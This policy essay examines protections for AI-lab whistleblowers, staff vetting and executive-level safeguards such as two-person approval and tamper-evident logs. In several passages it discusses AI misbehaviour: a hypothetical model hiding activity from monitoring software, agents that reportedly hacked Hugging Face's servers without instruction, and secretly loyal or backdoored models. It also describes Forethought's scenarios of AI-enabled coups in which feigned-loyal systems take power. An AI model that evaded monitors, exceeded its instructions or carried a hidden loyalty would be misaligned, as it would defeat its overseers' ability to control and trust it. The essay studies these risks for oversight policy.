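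The definition fits abuses of power especially badly. Suppose an employee learns that an executive has had a secret loyalty built into a model. A model that obeys that executive has not evaded its user's control, and it may never act without human oversight. LawAI notes that the definition leaves out crimes a model commits at a person's direction, however large. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity. The employee might still be able to report a breach of SB 53, such as false public statements by the lab about its safety framework, but protection would then depend on what the lab had published rather than on how dangerous the executive's plan was.

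Employees outside the covered group can still rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, including a violation of SB 53, to a government agency or a superior. It does not protect employees who warn about something dangerous but legal.

### Recipients and remedies under SB 53

A covered employee can warn the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The list does not include journalists or the public, even when the danger is imminent.

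Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person, but the law still allows it to.

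The anonymity is also weak. LawAI observes that nothing explicitly bars companies from trying to identify the author of a report, and that they could probably do so if few employees can use the channel. This would be easier for a lab that records activity on its own computers. An employee could avoid some of that monitoring by reporting from a private device, though the report's contents might still identify them.

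Proving retaliation is usually the hardest part of a case. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues comment that almost no one can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

SB 53 makes this easier in the cases it covers. The employee has to show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. Even if the employee did break the rules, the developer must show that it would have dismissed them for that breach alone.

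The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the punishment could frighten other staff, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order could be SB 53's most useful remedy, because an objector who returns to work within weeks may still be able to stop what they objected to. Employees who win can also recover legal fees.

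According to LawAI, the maximum state penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, a negligible amount for a frontier AI company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) mentions penalties of up to $1 million, but under the statute those apply to failures to publish, report or follow a safety framework.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

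New York, by contrast, removed whistleblower protections from its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act when it amended the law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original version protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended law on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

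New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's SB 53. It covers former employees and contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nothing illegal has happened. LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. DeLarco, Baron and McAdams, in *New York Dramatically Expands Whistleblower Protection Law with Sweeping Amendments*, list punitive damages and a jury trial among the remedies. A lab employee in Manhattan may therefore have better protection than a colleague in the same job in San Francisco.

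The European Union's AI Act extends a 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, effective since August 2, 2026. The directive, which each member state applies through its own law, protects employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff who have reasonable grounds to believe what they report. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation through their work. LawAI thinks the lack of this protection in SB 53 could deter people from reporting in the Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI.

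Under the directive, people can report inside the company or go directly to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. Staff can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. The directive covers only breaches of law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so many serious dangers would also involve a breach. An employee working in California might not be able to use much of this.

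The federal proposal is broader than SB 53 on almost every point. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would cover employees, contractors and former staff of any company that works on AI. They could report:

- any breach of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security
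- a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced AI system

The last of these would cover warnings like Leopold Aschenbrenner's about foreign spies. The second might well cover a secret loyalty, because it does not require 50 deaths or a model acting alone.

Workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Workers who won would get their jobs back with double back pay. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

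The bill has not become law. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed no action on it since its referral to a Senate committee in 2025. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, but Congress had not enacted them by early December.

### Sending safety findings to an outside evaluator

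A hypothetical engineer in California tests AI models for dangerous behavior. During ordinary use inside the lab, a new model starts hiding its activity from the monitoring software. Managers play the problem down. The lab has hired a nonprofit evaluator to study a narrower question, and the engineer sends the evaluator the full test results. The lab fires the engineer for sharing confidential information.

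| Law | Is the evaluator a protected recipient? | Is the subject covered? | Is the engineer covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Perhaps, if the engineer reasonably expects harm on the required scale or the lab broke a reporting rule | Probably, because of the job |
| RAISE Act | No whistleblower section | No whistleblower section | No whistleblower section |
| New York's general law | No | Probably | Only if New York law governs the job |
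| EU directive | Probably not | If it suggests a breach of the AI Act | Doubtful for someone working in California |
| Federal bill, if Congress passes it | Uncertain | Probably, since managers failed to respond | Yes |

In every row where the law offers any protection, the problem is that the engineer sent the file to the evaluator. If the engineer had sent it to California's attorney general instead, SB 53 would probably have applied, though a court might still have had to decide whether the danger was large enough.

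The answer could depend on the evaluator's exact role. The EU directive lets a company hire an outside body to run its reporting channel, so the engineer would have a better case if the lab had hired the evaluator to do that. The federal bill protects reports to a person "working for the employer" who the worker reasonably believes can investigate. An evaluator under contract to the lab might count, but the lab could reply that the evaluator had authority to investigate only the narrower question.

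Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly lets staff report concerns to an independent expert, as the Right to Warn letter asked. This is a serious omission, because an evaluator is more likely than a state lawyer to understand test results. LawAI says that California's agencies still need expertise to assess such reports, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. SB 53 also doesn't protect evaluation companies, so a lab can stop working with one that asks awkward questions.

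The problem will probably come up more often. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. It also describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside the labs. Staff could talk to those evaluators with much less risk than to external auditors, since a government evaluator is far more likely to count as a "federal authority" under SB 53.

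### Leaks and trade secret immunity

Labs can object that wider protection would shelter people who leak secrets. An employee might sincerely misjudge a danger and hand a competitor's consultant the design of an unreleased model. A spy caught copying files could claim to have been gathering evidence. Outside evaluators may also be easier to hack than the lab. Some safety findings are dangerous in themselves, such as instructions that get a model to help make a pathogen.

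Federal law is already meant to address this objection for some reports. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people are immune from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include it in a court filing made under seal. These provisions let officials see the evidence without revealing it to competitors or the public. SB 53 similarly exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law and directs officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on.

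This answers much of the objection, because a spy gains little from a rule that only permits confidential reports to officials. But the immunity has large gaps. It covers only reports of suspected violations of law, so it may not cover warnings about legal but dangerous activity. It protects against trade secret claims, but not every claim a lab might bring under a confidentiality agreement, and it does not stop the lab from firing the person. It also does not protect the engineer who wrote to the evaluator, unless the evaluator was a government body.

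Relying on officials also assumes that they are independent of whoever is abusing power. If a lab's leaders were working with people in the federal government, a confidential report to a federal agency might reach someone who already knew about the abuse. Being able to report to a state attorney general or, under the federal bill, to any member of Congress therefore matters a lot, because a member of the opposition has reasons to act that an agency head may lack.

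### The labs' own policies

Companies can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy gives staff a hotline that takes anonymous reports, bans retaliation, and acknowledges that staff may go to regulators. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

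In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, with a route to the board for complaints about the official in charge of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which encourages companies to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and not to retaliate against those who inform the authorities.

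These promises are worth having, but the companies wrote most of them and can change them. Employees might also struggle to enforce them in court. OpenAI already had its policy when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, but the policy did not settle whether their contacts with outsiders were legitimate.

There is little evidence on how often staff use any of these channels. No frontier lab appears to publish how many reports it receives or what happens to them. From January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual report that combines and anonymizes information from the covered employees' disclosures the office has reviewed. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the labs have few serious problems, that they fix them internally, or that employees are afraid to report them.

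The best-documented internal warnings achieved little. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about security before the Hugging Face attack. The executives were the right people to warn, but they decided against the employees.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon skipped the formal channels and announced on X on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity.

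At least two researchers who still worked at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Their replies suggest that Anthropic's staff could criticize the whole industry fairly freely, at least while so many people were watching. The replies are weaker evidence of what would happen to an employee who accused a particular Anthropic executive of wrongdoing.

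Solender reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. House Republican leaders showed little interest. On September 14, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were debating whether to require AI companies to take reasonable precautions. The New York City Council invited Coxon to testify on October 5.

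Coxon was only partly responsible for the political attention, because many politicians were already alarmed that the labs' agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer. Two days after Coxon's posts, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a Senate bill might appear the following week, so work on it had probably begun before he resigned. But a confidential report to an attorney general could hardly have drawn so much attention so quickly.

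Publicity suited Coxon's message because he was warning about the direction of a whole industry and did not need to reveal secrets. Someone with evidence of one executive's misconduct would have to publish documents to be believed, and could then face a lawsuit that a confidential report might have avoided. Resigning also ends a person's access to new evidence. If a critic takes no proof when leaving, an executive trying to gather power might welcome the resignation.

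As of December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious federal bills on frontier AI, none of which had passed. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The Senate draft from September, however, would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That bill gained support from one researcher's resignation, but depending on its final wording, it could have removed the protection other researchers had under SB 53.

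## Proposals to clear lab staff and to put executives under the same controls

Whistleblower laws help only if somebody at a lab knows about an abuse and is willing to report it. As AI takes over more of the labs' work, there may be fewer such people. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups makes this point and names the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup. It still recommends strong information security. Other proposals would have the government help vet lab staff, which could protect the models but would also give whoever does the vetting new power over who may work on them.

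### How AI could help a few people seize power

Nobody can take over a country alone. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and can fail if enough of them refuse. Forethought argues that advanced AI could make that cooperation unnecessary.

Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to those leaders. This might not take an openly sinister decision. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a lab builds AI engineers that follow any legal instruction, because managers think stricter ethical limits would hurt productivity. The AI engineers would then carry out legal but unethical instructions that help prepare a coup. In another, an army buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict.

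An AI system could also have a secret loyalty. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to hide a loyalty in the next generation of models. Those models would help design the following generation, and so on, until secretly loyal systems were running weapons, without any employee needing to know.

Finally, a few people could keep the most powerful models to themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a lab could run millions or billions of human-level AI workers, if each were as efficient as a human brain. Someone with exclusive access could use them to work on weapons, hacking, propaganda and political strategy. Exclusive access would also make a secret loyalty easier to hide, because outside auditors would have only weaker models to help them look for it.

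Foreign agents and government officials might also try to plant a secret loyalty. Forethought considers project leaders the greatest risk because they direct the AI workforce that would plant it.

### Fewer people who could refuse or report

Suppose that several employees know about a hidden change to a model, and that each has the same independent chance of reporting it. If *n* people know and each reports with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Some invented numbers show how quickly this can fall:

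| Employees who know | If each has a 5% chance of reporting | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |

Automation reduces the number of employees who know about a secret, and controls that frighten employees make each of them less likely to report it. Colleagues don't decide independently, since one dismissal can silence a whole team and one person speaking up can encourage others. But either change makes secrecy much easier, and both could happen at a lab at once.

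Automation would also leave fewer employees for a foreign state to recruit, so executives would make up a larger share of the insiders who could pose a threat.

The AI systems might refuse requests that employees no longer can. Forethought wants developers to train them to turn down requests to insert secret loyalties or get around security. A leader couldn't threaten such a system with dismissal, but could switch to a version without that training. Labs already make versions of their models without the usual safety filters, for testing and other purposes, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* describes. The reliability of the refusals would therefore depend on the rules about who can train and run those versions.

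### Weak points in the argument

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the danger depends on AI much more capable than any that existed then. Part of that gap has since narrowed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers without anyone telling them to, so AI that can hack on a leader's behalf no longer seems far off.

However, hacking skill is not enough to run a country. Loyal AI systems matter most once armies and governments depend on them, and armies have good reasons to be cautious about adopting them. Forethought expects competition between countries to weaken that caution, and adds that a plotter might need only a fraction of a country's forces, because a few battalions were enough for some past coups. But coups have been rare in established democracies, and seizing a capital is easier than making courts, tax offices and state governments obey afterwards.

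The agents in the Hugging Face attack were not doing what their developer wanted, which is also a reason to doubt that AI systems would be dependable accomplices. Forethought answers that a leader might still attempt a coup with systems that only pretended to be loyal, and that the coup might succeed until the systems took power themselves.

It is also unclear how well anyone could hide a complicated loyalty in a model. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they meet a trigger, but the hidden behavior in those experiments was simple. Training a model to serve one person's interests for years, in situations nobody foresaw, would be much harder. The plotter would also have to get the altered model adopted as the lab's main one, and repeat this for each new model until the models could pass the loyalty on themselves. Each attempt would give the remaining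 staff another chance to notice.

Competition between labs should also help. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all train frontier models, and a leader whose rivals have similar models can't count on overpowering everyone else. Forethought agrees that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous, but still sees a serious risk if there are several. One lab could also pull ahead if its AI began to speed up the lab's research.

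Most of these objections concern how soon the danger could arrive, which affects how much a lab should spend on it now. They are weaker as reasons to wait, because a leader who has no plans to seize power has much less reason to resist approval rules and logs than one who already sees an opportunity.

### Why Forethought still recommends strong security

Forethought wants security that would stop anyone, including the senior executives in charge of it, from secretly altering a model or using a version without guardrails. It also wants labs to tell outsiders what their models can do and how the labs use their computing power, and to give several independent groups access to the best models.

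The recommendations are compatible if a lab limits who can change or copy a model while letting more people use it and know what it does. Ordinary insider threat programs tend to restrict all of these. Forethought itself warns that executives could demand exclusive access to the best models on security grounds, so a lab that adopted only the restrictions could make a power grab easier.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It has more confidence in safeguards that no single person can cancel, such as government oversight. But its list of likely culprits also includes heads of state and military officials, so giving a government control over the labs would only change who could seize power.

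### The case for clearing lab staff

A lab can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but not the intelligence files that might show a foreign state has recruited them. Gekker and colleagues point out that labs have limited access to classified information about the state-backed attackers they face. They estimate that a lab would need at least five years and active government support to reach the highest of RAND's five security levels. They suggest enhanced background checks for jobs with access to sensitive AI capabilities.

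Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who did not place those checks among their top ten priorities. They ranked a national strategy to deter theft first, and their list included several technical protections, such as tamper-proof hardware for model weights. Vetting therefore has support among security specialists, but they don't see it as the main answer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner went much further in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He argued that labs close to superintelligence would need government clearances for researchers, constant monitoring, and strict separation between teams. These controls would have given a lab even more ways to remove an employee like him.

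Full clearances would have one advantage over most private vetting: they would cover top executives. A defense contractor that wants to handle classified information must have a senior manager who holds a clearance at the same level as the company's. That manager appoints the official who runs the company's insider threat program. But clearance investigators look mainly for foreign ties, debts, dishonesty and other weaknesses that a spy could exploit, and an executive who simply wanted more power might have none of them.

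### The cost for foreign nationals

Under an executive order from 1995, only US citizens can normally get a clearance. Agencies can give non-citizens with special expertise limited access to classified information, but this is meant to be rare. Requiring clearances for all research staff would therefore seriously harm American labs. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, roughly as many as in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but investigators may still take longer to vet applicants with family abroad.

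A clearance rule would also remove a legal protection for refugees and many permanent residents. Employers generally may not reject them because of their citizenship unless the government requires it. Researchers on temporary work visas have even less security because, if a lab dismisses them, they usually have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. This gives whoever controls their access a great deal of leverage over them.

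Withdrawing a clearance can also harm the country that does it. In 1950 the US government withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because of alleged Communist ties. It kept him from leaving for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of Chinese missiles.

Foreign states put pressure on their citizens abroad, sometimes through relatives at home, so labs can't ignore nationality altogether. A narrower rule would require clearances only for the few people who can copy a model's weights or alter its final training. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 1956, when it limited summary dismissals to jobs that directly affect national security. The narrower rule would let most foreign researchers keep their jobs, though it could close some of the most important posts to them.

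### Who would gain the power to exclude

If lab staff needed full security clearances, the government would decide who could work at a lab. A researcher fired by OpenAI can apply to Anthropic, but one who lost a clearance would be shut out of every lab that required one. Presidents have wide power over clearances, and Donald Trump has already used it against critics. NOTUS said the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon illustrated the differing interests of government and private firms. In a dispute like that, the government could threaten the clearances of a lab's most important staff.

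The current policy is milder. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, Trump directed defense, energy and intelligence officials to develop security partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. The partnerships may include help with vetting personnel, but the memorandum does not require any lab to accept help or to clear its staff.

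Informal help from an agency could leave an applicant with fewer rights than a formal clearance process would. A contractor's employee who loses a clearance can normally get written reasons and a hearing under Eisenhower's 1960 order. If an agency tells a lab that somebody looks risky, the lab can turn the person away without explanation, and secrecy rules may prevent it from giving one. The memorandum sets out no procedure for the person to respond. Either the lab or the agency could therefore keep out a researcher who had annoyed it, and the researcher would have no neutral body to turn to.

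Labs might also find it hard to decline help with vetting. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without government approval. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. Refusing help with vetting would not by itself break these policies, but a company hoping for an exception might not want to refuse.

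### The order and accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on AI safety. Trump also signed an executive order that day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the order directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

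The accord says nothing about vetting, clearing or monitoring staff in the detailed account given by webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The companies committed themselves to four layers of checks on their models:

- controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work
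- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which hears from the control teams and the auditors and makes sure that problems get fixed

These checks might still detect a secret loyalty, because a model that has one does not behave as intended. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

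The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a board of about ten people to police AI safety. If he chose its members, the board might not be very independent of the executives it watched. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, and he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

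An earlier order does mention insiders. Trump's order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme for labs to show the government their most capable models before release. The government's access is subject to "insider-risk" protections, which seem to be aimed at officials who handle the models, not at the labs' own staff. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

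There may be personnel terms that are not public. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the government's arrangements with AI companies were confidential in August. The June memorandum also provided for a classified annex.

### Two-person approval that binds executives

Under a two-person rule, nobody could copy a model's weights, change its final training or open an employee's messages without a second person's approval. The rule would stop an executive acting alone as well as a rogue engineer.

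A two-person rule fails if the second person depends on the first for a job, or is an AI system that the executive controls. Many such rules also don't apply to the leader. Two officers must act together to launch an American nuclear missile, but the president can order the launch without anyone else's consent. A lab could avoid this by requiring approval from someone whom the chief executive can't dismiss. It would also need to ensure that no administrator could quietly switch the rule off, and that any emergency override alerted the directors at once.

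Labs have adopted part of this design. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to its weights required more than one approval, and Anthropic said in May 2025 that its ASL-3 protections included a two-party rule for weights. Neither has said publicly whether its chief executive could overrule a refusal, or whether reading an employee's messages requires a second approval.

### Logs held by an outside party

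A lab could record every change to a model and every search of employees' messages, and give an outside custodian the means to detect tampering. The custodian wouldn't need to see any secrets. Software can turn each log entry into a short code, called a hash, in such a way that altering the entry changes the code. If each code also depends on the one before it, the chain looks like this, where *H* is the hashing function:

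code for entry *n* = *H*(code for entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

The lab sends each code to the custodian as soon as it creates the entry. If an executive later edited an old entry, its code and all the codes after it would no longer match the custodian's copies. An auditor could then show that somebody had changed the record, though not what it originally contained. To recover deleted entries, the custodian would also have to hold an encrypted copy of the log.

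This would make it much harder to hide an improper search or invent a justification afterwards. It would not reveal activity that was never logged, such as the FBI's uncounted filter searches or the Credit Suisse managers' chats on outside apps. It would also achieve little if no one has the right to inspect the entries, or if the lab can replace a custodian who complains. No frontier lab has announced such an arrangement.

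### Security teams that report to independent directors

If the head of security reported to directors who don't work for the company, a chief executive would find it harder to open an investigation into a critic or close one into a friend. The directors would also have to control the head of security's appointment, pay and dismissal, because a quarterly presentation to the board would not protect a head of security who had bad news about the chief executive.

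Since 2002, US law has required listed companies to have a committee of independent directors that hires the outside auditor and receives anonymous complaints about accounting. The September accord would extend this arrangement to AI models, and a lab could fairly easily add staff investigations to the same committee's work. So far the signatories have only promised the committee, and no frontier lab has said that its insider-risk investigators report to such a committee.

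The design depends on directors being able to keep their seats after opposing management. Three of the four OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 left the board within weeks. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him. Independent directors may also lack the technical knowledge to notice what a security chief has left out.

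### Written charges and appeal to a neutral panel

A lab could promise employees accused of a security breach written charges, time to answer and an appeal to people outside the company before any dismissal became final. Many American union contracts work this way. The employer has to convince an arbitrator whom both sides accept that it has a good reason for the dismissal.

This would discourage vague or shifting accusations. It would help against selective punishment only if the panel could see how the lab had treated others who broke the same rule. In October 2026, such a panel could have compared OpenAI's evidence against Korbak, Wang and Balesni with their accounts, without publishing secrets.

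The lab could still suspend a suspect's access immediately, so a real spy would gain little time. But a spy might learn from the charges how the lab had detected them, so some evidence would have to go only to the panel and a lawyer the lab trusted with it. That would bring back some of the unfairness of the loyalty hearings. The process would also fail if the company picked the panel, as Lewis Strauss did for Oppenheimer, or if an appeal took so long that the employee accepted money to leave. No frontier lab is known to offer its staff such an appeal.

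### Confidential reports to regulators

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that labs tell regulators about their insider defenses in a confidential annex, since a public description could help a thief. The annex would cover:

- how the lab vets people for high-risk jobs
- how it handles employees who behave suspiciously, and how many it flagged
- how many people have each kind of access, including access to models with reduced safety filters
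- which sensitive operations need more than one person's approval
- security violations and breaches

Regulators could then spot a lab that had left its weights exposed or was flagging far more employees than its competitors were. They would learn more about misuse if the lab also had to report how many of the flagged employees had previously raised concerns, and whether the same monitoring covered executives.

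Part of the legal basis already exists. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU's code of practice goes further by requiring its signatories to protect against insider threats and describe their security measures to the AI Office. But the two state laws set no minimum standard for labs' safeguards and give labs wide discretion over what to report.

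A regulator would also rely on the lab's own figures, and might not have the staff to question them. Because the annex would be secret, journalists and employees could not point out its mistakes.

No lab has announced that it sends regulators a full annex of this kind, though a lab could do so without announcing it. Anthropic has publicly disclosed at least one weakness. It wrote in its February 2026 risk report that stopping sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".
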